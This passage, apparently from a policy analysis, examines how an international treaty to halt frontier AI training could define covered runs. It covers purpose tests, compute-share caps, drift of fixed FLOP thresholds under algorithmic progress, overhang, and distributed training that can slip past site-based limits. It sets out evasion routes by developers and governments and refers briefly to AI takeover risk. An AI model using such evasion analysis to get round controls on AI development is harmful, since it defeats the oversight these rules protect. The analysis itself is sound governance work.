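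The analogy is weaker where a permitted purpose needs general ability. Chemists know roughly how much of a toxic substance a vaccine factory needs, but nobody can say how much general training a good medical assistant needs, and more of it usually helps. A developer acting in bad faith could train a frontier model, name customer service as its purpose, and truthfully argue that customers benefit from a more capable model. The treaty would therefore have to leave general-purpose models off the list of permitted purposes or allow them only up to a fixed size, which would bring back a numerical limit. A purpose-based ban also does little to prevent accidents, which are much more likely in AI training than in filling shells with nerve gas.

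Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also disputed which purposes it allows. They argued for years over whether police could spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and in 2021 a majority decided that this was not a legitimate form of law enforcement. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. No member made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years.

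Scher and colleagues borrow these "challenge inspections" for the MIRI draft. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could apparently refuse one at its own sites. An AI treaty with a purpose-based ban would depend on such inspections more than a treaty with a numerical limit, because it is harder to judge a purpose from a distance than to detect a large group of chips.

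### Presuming the developer's aim

The MIRI draft's ban on seeking superintelligence also depends on purpose. Because developers may deny that aim, the draft includes a legal presumption that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it violates the limits in the article on training and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it.

The EU lets a developer rebut its presumption about a model. The MIRI clause instead presumes that the developer was trying to build superintelligence, and it mentions no way to rebut this. The presumption would apply to a weather bureau that trained a forecasting model with 2 × 10^24 operations without asking permission, even if all the bureau's work concerned weather. The bureau could have argued its case earlier by applying for an exemption. Having that argument before training suits a halt better than the EU's approach, because if a developer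 wrongly wins an argument after training, the dangerous model already exists.

The clause also saves time. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to verify compliance in parallel, each using its own intelligence. Either could apply the presumption to what it found without proving intent or waiting for a joint decision that the other could veto. The drawback is that a technical breach becomes an accusation of the most serious kind. The draft includes a process for resolving disputes, partly to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions", its term for measures against a suspected violator.

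A government acting in bad faith would dispute the count of operations and could also exploit the word "limits". An unreported run of 5 × 10^23 operations breaks the duty to report, but it is below the ban, so it may not violate a limit. Any run above 10^22 operations must use only techniques on an approved list, which the draft calls the AI Technique Whitelist, and it is also unclear whether using an unlisted technique violates a "limit". The drafters could remove the doubt by naming the paragraphs that trigger the presumption.

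The whitelist makes the draft a hybrid in a second way, because a run above 10^22 operations has to satisfy a rule about methods as well as size. It lists the allowed training methods, so a method invented after the drafting date is forbidden at that scale until the technical body approves it. Under the chemical schedules, which list suspect substances, a new substance escapes routine inspection until someone adds it. The whitelist's default is much safer for a treaty that may wait years for activation. A developer would probably describe every new method as a minor variant of an approved one, so the entries would have to be quite specific to prevent that.

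### Defining the developer

Some laws depend partly on who is training the model. California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers". To qualify, a company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Because the definition requires both, a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales would fall outside the category however large its training runs were, and so would a state laboratory that sells nothing.

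A revenue test makes sense in a law meant to spare small companies paperwork, but revenue has little to do with danger. Spending on AI research, the measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, is closer to what a halt would be meant to stop. It would also hold up better than any test of the model as training methods change, because an organisation that spends billions on AI research deserves inspection whether it is pretraining, doing reinforcement learning or using a method nobody has thought of yet.

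Spending is a poor way to find small developers, though. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs about a million dollars, far below any plausible spending threshold. A treaty could use an "either" rule, with inspections for any organisation that spends more than a set amount or plans a run above a set size.

Auditors would use annual accounts to decide who is covered, so their information would be up to a year old. A company could divide its research among firms that look independent. A government could put the cost of a laboratory in a classified defence budget. It could also argue about exchange rates, since the same amount in dollars pays for more researchers in some countries than in others. Inflation would lower the real value of a fixed threshold over a long wait, though that error at least brings more organisations under inspection.

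### Limiting the share of compute for research

Another approach limits how a company uses its total compute rather than singling out any training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes that AI companies use at most 15% of their compute to improve AI capabilities, compared with about two-thirds in its example of a company without a cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as MIRI's agreement.

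Companies would log every job on their chips, including how long it ran and on what type of chip, and sort the jobs into categories. "Capabilities" compute would include any job that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and using existing models to help with any of these. Each company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

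Capabilities research is hard to separate from other work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows progress, is hard to evade by relabelling work, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and for customers, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

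That last simplification is reasonable for a slowdown but risky for a halt. If a company has a million H100-equivalents, one per cent of them is 10,000. At half their rated 16-bit speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in just over two days.

In its August proposal, AI Futures Project tried to avoid drawing the line. It suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research in the published part would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This incentive could work well among rival companies but backfire under an international halt, because publication would give better training methods to anyone still willing to use them.

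Auditing would have to be very good. In the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that basic auditing could not withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that the obvious way to cheat on almost any such restriction is to do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. A treaty would therefore need an inventory of chips as well as audits of known companies.

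A percentage cap doesn't rely on a number of operations that could become outdated, but it also doesn't limit the absolute amount of compute used for research. If a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 15% and then quadruples its total compute, the research uses the equivalent of 60% of the original total, almost as much as before. A party acting in bad faith could also meet the cap on paper without reducing research. Suppose a laboratory uses all of its 100,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research. If its government merges it with a cloud company that has 600,000 and uses them only to serve customers, the share falls to about 14%, within the cap, and no researcher has to stop work. A halt would have to set the cap at zero, or express it as an absolute amount of compute, and specify which organisations count as one.

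A cap can also depend on a capability test. IFP, an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the policy would encourage it to move resources to customers, new applications or safety work. A treaty drafted in advance could use such a threshold to activate a cap. However, the company would be the first to know that it had exceeded the threshold, and it would have a strong incentive to interpret the results in its own favor.

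Two restrictions can also apply at once. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on AI R&D compute with a freeze, which bars companies from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research. Politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the freeze matters more in the long run. The combination would make the merger trick less useful, since the merged company would have to do its research without its strongest models. But auditors would have to judge what each model can do and what each job is for, and a company could dispute both judgments.

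## Algorithmic efficiency: how a fixed number changes its meaning

Most hybrid definitions still contain a compute threshold, as a filter, a presumption or an outright ban. As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing that threshold. How fast this happens depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls.

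### The drift formula

Suppose efficiency improves g-fold a year, so that each year an equally capable model takes 1/g as many operations to train. A run of T operations that starts t years after the drafting date then does the work of

T × g^t

operations with drafting-date methods. Researchers call this product the run's effective compute. Negotiators may also want to know when a limit of T will permit a model that used to take F operations. That happens when T × g^t = F, which gives

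t = ln(F/T) / ln(g)

The MIRI draft bans training runs above T = 10^24 FLOP. The top of Heim and Koessler's range for frontier models in mid-2024 is F = 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times T.

| Yearly gain (g) | Loosening after two years | Loosening after five years | Time until 10^24 does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9-fold | 243-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 36-fold | 7,776-fold | 2.6 years |
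| 10 | 100-fold | 100,000-fold | 2.0 years |

Over two years, the highest of these rates loosens the limit 11 times as much as the lowest. Over five years, the difference is more than 400-fold, so a treaty whose halt may be many years away depends heavily on a rate that nobody knows well.

The draft's lower threshold changes meaning in the same way. A run just under 10^22 operations needs no approval or monitoring. Five years after drafting, at g = 3, a run of that size would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10^24 operations did on the drafting date, which is more than the ban allowed then. At g = 6, it would achieve as much as 7.8 × 10^25 did.

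### Estimates of the yearly gain

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. They adapted the scaling law for pretraining loss so that each parameter and training token counted for more each year, then derived their estimate from the growth rate that best fitted the data. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64, recalculated with newer data, in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

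*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led, relates each model's training compute and release date to a capability score built from many benchmarks. Its main method estimates that efficiency grows sixfold a year, with intervals that range from 2 to 50 across model families, and a simpler regression gives twentyfold. As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched an earlier frontier model with less compute. The compute needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they consider this method quite unreliable.

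OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That gap mostly reflects the difference between the two companies. Treating it as a month of progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho's statistical model has a related weakness because it assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

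The highest serious estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, MIRI took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold gain a year. An average weighted toward the capability levels MIRI trusted most gives 60-fold, so the compute needed halves every two months. Overall, MIRI expected about a twentyfold gain in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

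All these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used. Kaplan wrote in December that public compute estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind recent models but not older ones, they will underestimate g. These estimates of g also mostly miss gains from post-training, for which there is little public data.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that algorithmic efficiency, counting post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A run within MIRI's limit could then do the work of a 10^26 run after 6.6 years at the low end of that interval, or 1.2 years at the high end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a more modest range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

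The right rate depends on what worries the negotiators. MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Part of that fall comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger one's output. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for estimating when a low limit will permit a copy of today's best model, and a figure of ten or twenty seems reasonable. But distillation cannot by itself produce a model more capable than any in existence, so a lower rate may be right for estimating when the limit will permit such a model.

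### Gains that depend on scale

The drift formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but many methods save proportionally more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25.

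Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained models of two designs at many sizes. One was the LSTM, which language researchers once used widely, and the other was the transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, they estimate that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold in a decade:

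- about 350-fold from the move to the transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data
- 2.6-fold from every other change they studied that helps equally at all sizes

At around 10^23 operations, the gain in algorithmic efficiency is about 2.2-fold a year. At 10^16 operations, the gain may be only twentyfold over the decade, or 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips over the same period.

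A low threshold should therefore drift more slowly than a high one. This supports the case for low limits, but only slightly for MIRI's, because 10^24 operations is above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found the large gains. The support might be stronger for the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations (fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs) and the result for large runs is extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude.

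If most of the gain came from one change of design, the yearly average is also a poor guide to how much efficiency will improve between the writing of a treaty and the halt. Efficiency might barely change in four years, or it might jump within one year because somebody invents a design as important as the transformer. Negotiators can allow for average drift by setting a lower limit, but they have no obvious way to choose a margin for a single large jump.

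Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithmic progress is only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, it would take 9.8 years before a run within MIRI's limit could do the work of a 10^26 run. Ho thinks data accounts for most of the overall gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, Ho points out, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

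DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, with only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% leaves out the compute for training BERT itself. A treaty's counting rule would probably leave it out too, so part of what looks like efficiency is compute that someone else has already used.

### Falling prices are a separate matter

The price of a given level of AI performance falls faster than the compute needed to reach it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between companies account for part of this. The paper estimates the remaining efficiency gain at about threefold a year by looking only at open models, where competition distorts prices less, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

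The drift formula should use the threefold figure, which has MIRI's limit failing after 4.2 years, rather than the full tenfold price fall, which gives 2.0. The tenfold fall includes cheaper chips, which do not affect a limit on operations because a run of 10^24 operations is the same size whatever it costs. Cheaper chips do increase the number of people who can afford to break the limit. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, the run that MIRI prices at about a million dollars would cost about $170,000 after five years.

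Even the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* concerns inference, the running of finished models, whereas a training limit depends on efficiency in training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares that figure with two other estimates, including a guess of about fourfold that Amodei made in 2025. The three estimates imply that the compute or cost for a given result halves every six, seven and a half, or eight months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because they measure different things.

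### The line at 10^26

President Biden's executive order adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023. Three years later, in late 2026, a developer training just under that threshold could match a training run that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 operations with 2023 methods if g = 3, or 2.2 × 10^28 if g = 6.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. If negotiators in 2023 had banned training above 10^26 operations to stop the next few generations of frontier models, one of the leading companies could have kept releasing better models for three years, mostly without breaking the ban.

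The case doesn't measure g cleanly, because reinforcement learning contributed a lot to these models and Anthropic may have distilled some of them from larger ones. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post about the figures, considers whether Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods introduced since then improve efficiency about threefold. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to train a model as good as Fable 5, and more for its successors. On those guesses, the line would have stopped Fable 5 but would narrowly fail to stop an equally capable model trained now.

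Applying the same guesses to MIRI's limit, with F = 3 × 10^26 and T = 10^24, gives a ratio of 300. A run within the limit could match Fable 5 after 5.2 years at g = 3, 3.2 years at g = 6 and 2.5 years at g = 10, counting from the methods Anthropic used for Fable 5. Whether that would be a disaster depends on whether a model like Fable 5 is dangerous. Fable 5 has been on general release since June 2026, with safeguards, but nobody could rely on safeguards in a model that an unknown developer had trained cheaply.

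### More models above the line

Training compute also grows, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. The compute used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if the trend continued until 2030, the largest training runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. A company whose runs are a hundredth the size of the leaders' and also grow fivefold a year would reach the leaders' present scale in 2.9 years (ln 100 / ln 5).

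The number of developers above the line can grow much faster than the budget of any one of them. Suppose one developer is at the line today, four have runs a fifth as large and 20 have runs a twenty-fifth as large. If all their budgets grow fivefold a year, five developers will have reached the line after one year and 25 after two. Dozens of models would already be above the MIRI limit when it took effect.

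David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expects something like this to happen at 10^25 operations, the number above which a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would treat models as frontier models. In October he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that the line is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's figures weaken the claim of a hundredfold gap, since the gap is less than tenfold for most of the Claude models of 2026.

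The forecast that more firms will cross the line is still plausible. It is a good objection to using a fixed number in a law about the handful of companies at the frontier, but a weaker one for a halt treaty. A start-up that trains a general-purpose model with 10^25 operations in 2030 may be ordinary for its time, but better methods would make its model more capable than any that a developer could have trained with the same number of operations in 2026. If the negotiators thought such a model too dangerous in 2026, they should not think it safer because 50 companies can now build it.

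Narrow models are different because they can grow without becoming more dangerous. A weather bureau that trains ever larger forecasting models will eventually cross any fixed line, so the treaty's exemption system would have to handle more cases each year. Activating the halt would also become politically harder, since it is easier to stop five companies' largest projects than the routine work of several hundred firms, even under the same treaty text.

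A fixed number therefore comes to permit models that are too capable while also covering ordinary firms. Raising it would spare those firms but permit still more capable models, and lowering it would do the opposite. Formulas that lower the limit over time address only the first problem.

### Why the waiting period is the hard part

The MIRI draft includes restrictions on research and a whitelist of approved techniques to slow the drift. According to MIRI's explanation of its limits, the whitelist would probably admit algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect, while inspectors would flag later ones. Every method invented between drafting and activation would therefore be legal.

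The drift formula can be split into two periods. If efficiency grows g-fold a year during a wait of w years, and h-fold a year during a halt that has lasted d years, a run of T operations does the work of

T × g^w × h^d

operations with drafting-date methods. Suppose the treaty waits five years at g = 6, and that the research limits then work so well that secret and accidental progress adds only 10% a year (h = 1.1). After a decade of the halt, the limit has loosened about 20,000-fold. Of this, the five years of waiting account for a factor of 7,776 and the ten years of the halt for a factor of 2.6. Better enforcement could at most remove the 2.6.

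MIRI allowed for a wait of one or two years, which would loosen its limit by a factor of 3 to 9 if efficiency triples each year. MIRI noted when it set the limit that recent data pointed to a much faster trend, and it later came to expect a twentyfold gain each year, which would loosen the limit by a factor of 20 to 400. MIRI is gambling that 10^24 operations will be too few to be dangerous, and waiting makes that gamble riskier. It is also gambling that illicit research during the halt will not make 10^22 operations enough, and each year of waiting gives illicit researchers a better starting point.

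Negotiators could instead freeze the whitelist at the drafting date, so developers would have to return to the old methods once the halt began. This would undo some of the drift in permitted runs, and it deserves more attention. But engineers would still know the newer methods, and inspectors would have to recognise them in code written to disguise them. A list of algorithms would also do little about better data, which may be the larger source of progress. An organisation training in secret would ignore the list, and progress made before the halt would have made its task easier.

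The treaty could also restrict research from the day it is signed and leave only the halt on training for later. That would address the problem directly, but it would require governments to stop companies from improving their products when, by assumption, those governments are not yet alarmed enough to stop training.

The rate of progress may also change during the wait. If g were 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in five successive years, the limit would loosen 5,760-fold, the product of the yearly gains. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could push the rate up. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained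 very uncertain about it.

In an extreme case, AI systems that had fully taken over AI research could improve themselves so quickly that any fixed number would be obsolete within months. Ho gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to five orders of magnitude of progress in one year, as much as the fastest row of the table reaches in five. He doubts this because many improvements only help in larger training runs, so progress that fast would also need more training compute. Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their own progress. A treaty that might not yet be in force during such a period would need a procedure for activating it within weeks.

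### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A halt on training that leaves research alone also creates what is often called an overhang, because researchers would keep discovering better methods that nobody was allowed to use in large runs. In their analysis of a cap on pretraining loss, Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak or be stolen, which would speed up developers outside the agreement. If a company broke the cap, or the parties relaxed it, the company could also catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without the cap.

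Somewhat less unused progress would accumulate under a compute limit than under a loss limit. A developer already at a loss cap can do little with a better pretraining method except save money, whereas a developer under a compute limit can apply it immediately to runs that are still legal. Some of the progress therefore appears during the halt, as drift, and the rest appears when the limit ends.

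Suppose a halt caps training runs at 10^24 operations for three years, and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. By the end, the largest permitted run would be equivalent to one of 2.2 × 10^26 operations using the methods of the activation date. If the parties then abandoned the treaty and a developer trained with 10^26 operations, that run would be equivalent to one of 2.2 × 10^28. Effective compute would jump a hundredfold in one step, an increase that might otherwise have taken a year or more.

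The size of this step is hard to predict because the benefit of some methods depends on scale. A technique that hardly helps at 10^24 operations might help a great deal at 10^26, so neither developers nor inspectors would know how much improvement had accumulated. On the other hand, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". After three years of being unable to test their ideas in large runs, researchers would find that some of those ideas failed, which would slow the catch-up.

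Plan A, a proposal that backslashN describes, would publish algorithmic progress rather than restrict it, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. backslashN thinks Anthropic's compute figures count against this idea, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, if they are not already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed and that the pause could not last as long. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

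Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on training alone would be worth having. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now. Three extra years could be very valuable if safety researchers and governments used them well, even if capabilities then caught up within one year. The parties might also keep the limit permanently or lift it gradually, which would prevent a sudden catch-up. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, since companies that move compute away from research, for example, can move it back.

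That reply is convincing for a delay with a clear purpose, but if governments drop the limit under commercial pressure after a year, having learned nothing, AI capabilities could jump faster and less predictably than if there had been no limit. Larsen and colleagues would much prefer to restrict research into pretraining algorithms as well. In a treaty without that restriction, the terms for ending the halt matter almost as much as the limit. If the limit rose tenfold at a time, with tests of the resulting models before each increase, developers would have to use the algorithmic progress accumulated during the halt in stages.

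## Distributed training: when many computers make one training run

Better algorithms also change where training can take place. Until recently, a large training run needed thousands of chips in one building. Companies now link data centres many kilometres apart, and in 2026 a loose network of participants finished training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. A limit on the total operations in a run still applies when the work is spread out like this, but a limit on what happens at one site, on one cluster of chips or in one country may not.

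### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of a batch of data, and each group calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results so that they all start the next batch with the same parameters. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each connection the data passes through adds a delay, and so does distance, because data in optical fibre moves at two-thirds of the speed of light.

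A home internet connection is far too slow for exchanging every update of a large model during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed. At that speed, exchanging one full update of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training would take some 5,000 years.

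Training in lockstep is also fragile, because one failed chip can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, reports a simulation of training on 2.4 million chips. With all the chips in lockstep, the system spent only 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for each other raised this to 86%. Companies therefore have a reason to divide their chips into such groups even when they could keep them together.

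### How low-communication training works

The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It adapts federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer. DiLoCo works in rounds:

1. Every site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data.
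2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, which can be as many as 500.
3. Each site calculates the difference between the parameters it started with and the ones it has now.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and starts the next round.

If θ is the shared set of parameters at the start of a round and θ₁ to θ_M are the versions that M sites end up with, the average difference is

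Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of the M versions. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a noticeably better model.

With 500 steps in a round, the sites need 500 times less bandwidth, and the model is only slightly worse. The penalty grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one data centre to train an equally good model. A per-run limit is therefore somewhat stricter for distributed training. A developer who spread 10^24 operations over eight sites would get a model about as good as one trained with 6.7 × 10^23 in a single data centre.

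Later methods reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes and using fewer bits for each. Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the wait at the end of a round. A central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

### The largest decentralised runs

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest decentralised pretraining run so far. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023,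 so the result was respectable but far from the frontier.

The table compares the run with two earlier runs over the internet and with Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford and uses donated data-centre chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives the model's size, and Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives its planned compute. The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the 6 × N × D formula.

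| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Internet |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet |
| Marin | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Data centre |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs, conducted over the internet, used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, and that used in frontier runs fivefold, so the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will. It considers much larger decentralised runs technically feasible but thinks their organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips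 this decade.

That is reassuring if a treaty sets its limit near the frontier, but much less so if the limit is 10^24 operations. Covenant-72B used almost half that many, and at 20-fold growth a year, the largest run doubles in size about every three months. Epoch AI also considers Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, its network was fast enough to perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, 20 times the MIRI limit.

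### The run, the cluster and the territory

A definition of covered training can refer to the run (the operations that produce a model), the cluster (the chips that perform them) or the territory (the site or country where the chips are). When a run takes place in one building, all three definitions usually cover the same training, so drafters may not notice which one their text depends on.

Suppose laboratories in four countries train one model together using DiLoCo. Each laboratory performs 3 × 10^23 operations, and the links between them carry one gigabit per second.

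| The treaty covers more than 10^24 FLOP | Operations that count | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| in one run, wherever it takes place | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| at one site | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| in one country | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| on one cluster, if a cluster needs links above 25 Gbit/s | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| on one cluster, if a cluster is any set of chips working together | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

The four laboratories end up with the same model in every row. The limit on the run still applies legally, but inspectors would need records from all four laboratories to add up the total.

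Companies are already linking data centres into single clusters, which makes "site" a doubtful unit for defining a training run. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that WhiteFibre offers two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one logical cluster. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single buildings. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

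*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. The distinction matters for a treaty because a company with a dozen sites is clearly responsible for its run and can report the total compute used, while a community run may have nobody who is clearly responsible for it or able to report its total.

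### Does distribution defeat compute thresholds?

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball argued that decentralised training might undermine rules based on compute thresholds. Ball's main example is a rule that data centres must identify any customer who rents enough compute to train a very large model. The rule applies to one facility at a time, so if several facilities share a run, it may apply to none of them. Ball thought progress in decentralised training was likely because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it, including big companies short of electricity, universities with a few hundred chips each and Chinese developers under US export controls. Ball concluded that a lasting policy would need something other than compute thresholds.

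Ball was careful about the technical claims because it was not clear at the time whether training could be divided among data centres with different owners, or how many sites could take part. Independent owners have since trained one model together, Covenant-72B, though at a scale well below the frontier.

Transformer collected several replies. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said only around a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier run, even across many locations, so governments have few companies to watch. Many small data centres would still cost millions or billions of dollars, and connecting them would take large construction projects. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training.

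The reply about cost is strong for frontier runs but weak at 10^24, where MIRI estimates that a whole run costs about a million dollars. The reply about speed has become weaker, because Covenant-72B's participants lost only about 5% of their time to communication. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might be easier to distribute because its chips exchange updates less often, though Erdil called this highly uncertain. Epoch AI's later survey supports the warning. To train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 800 machines connected over the internet generated attempts at tasks.

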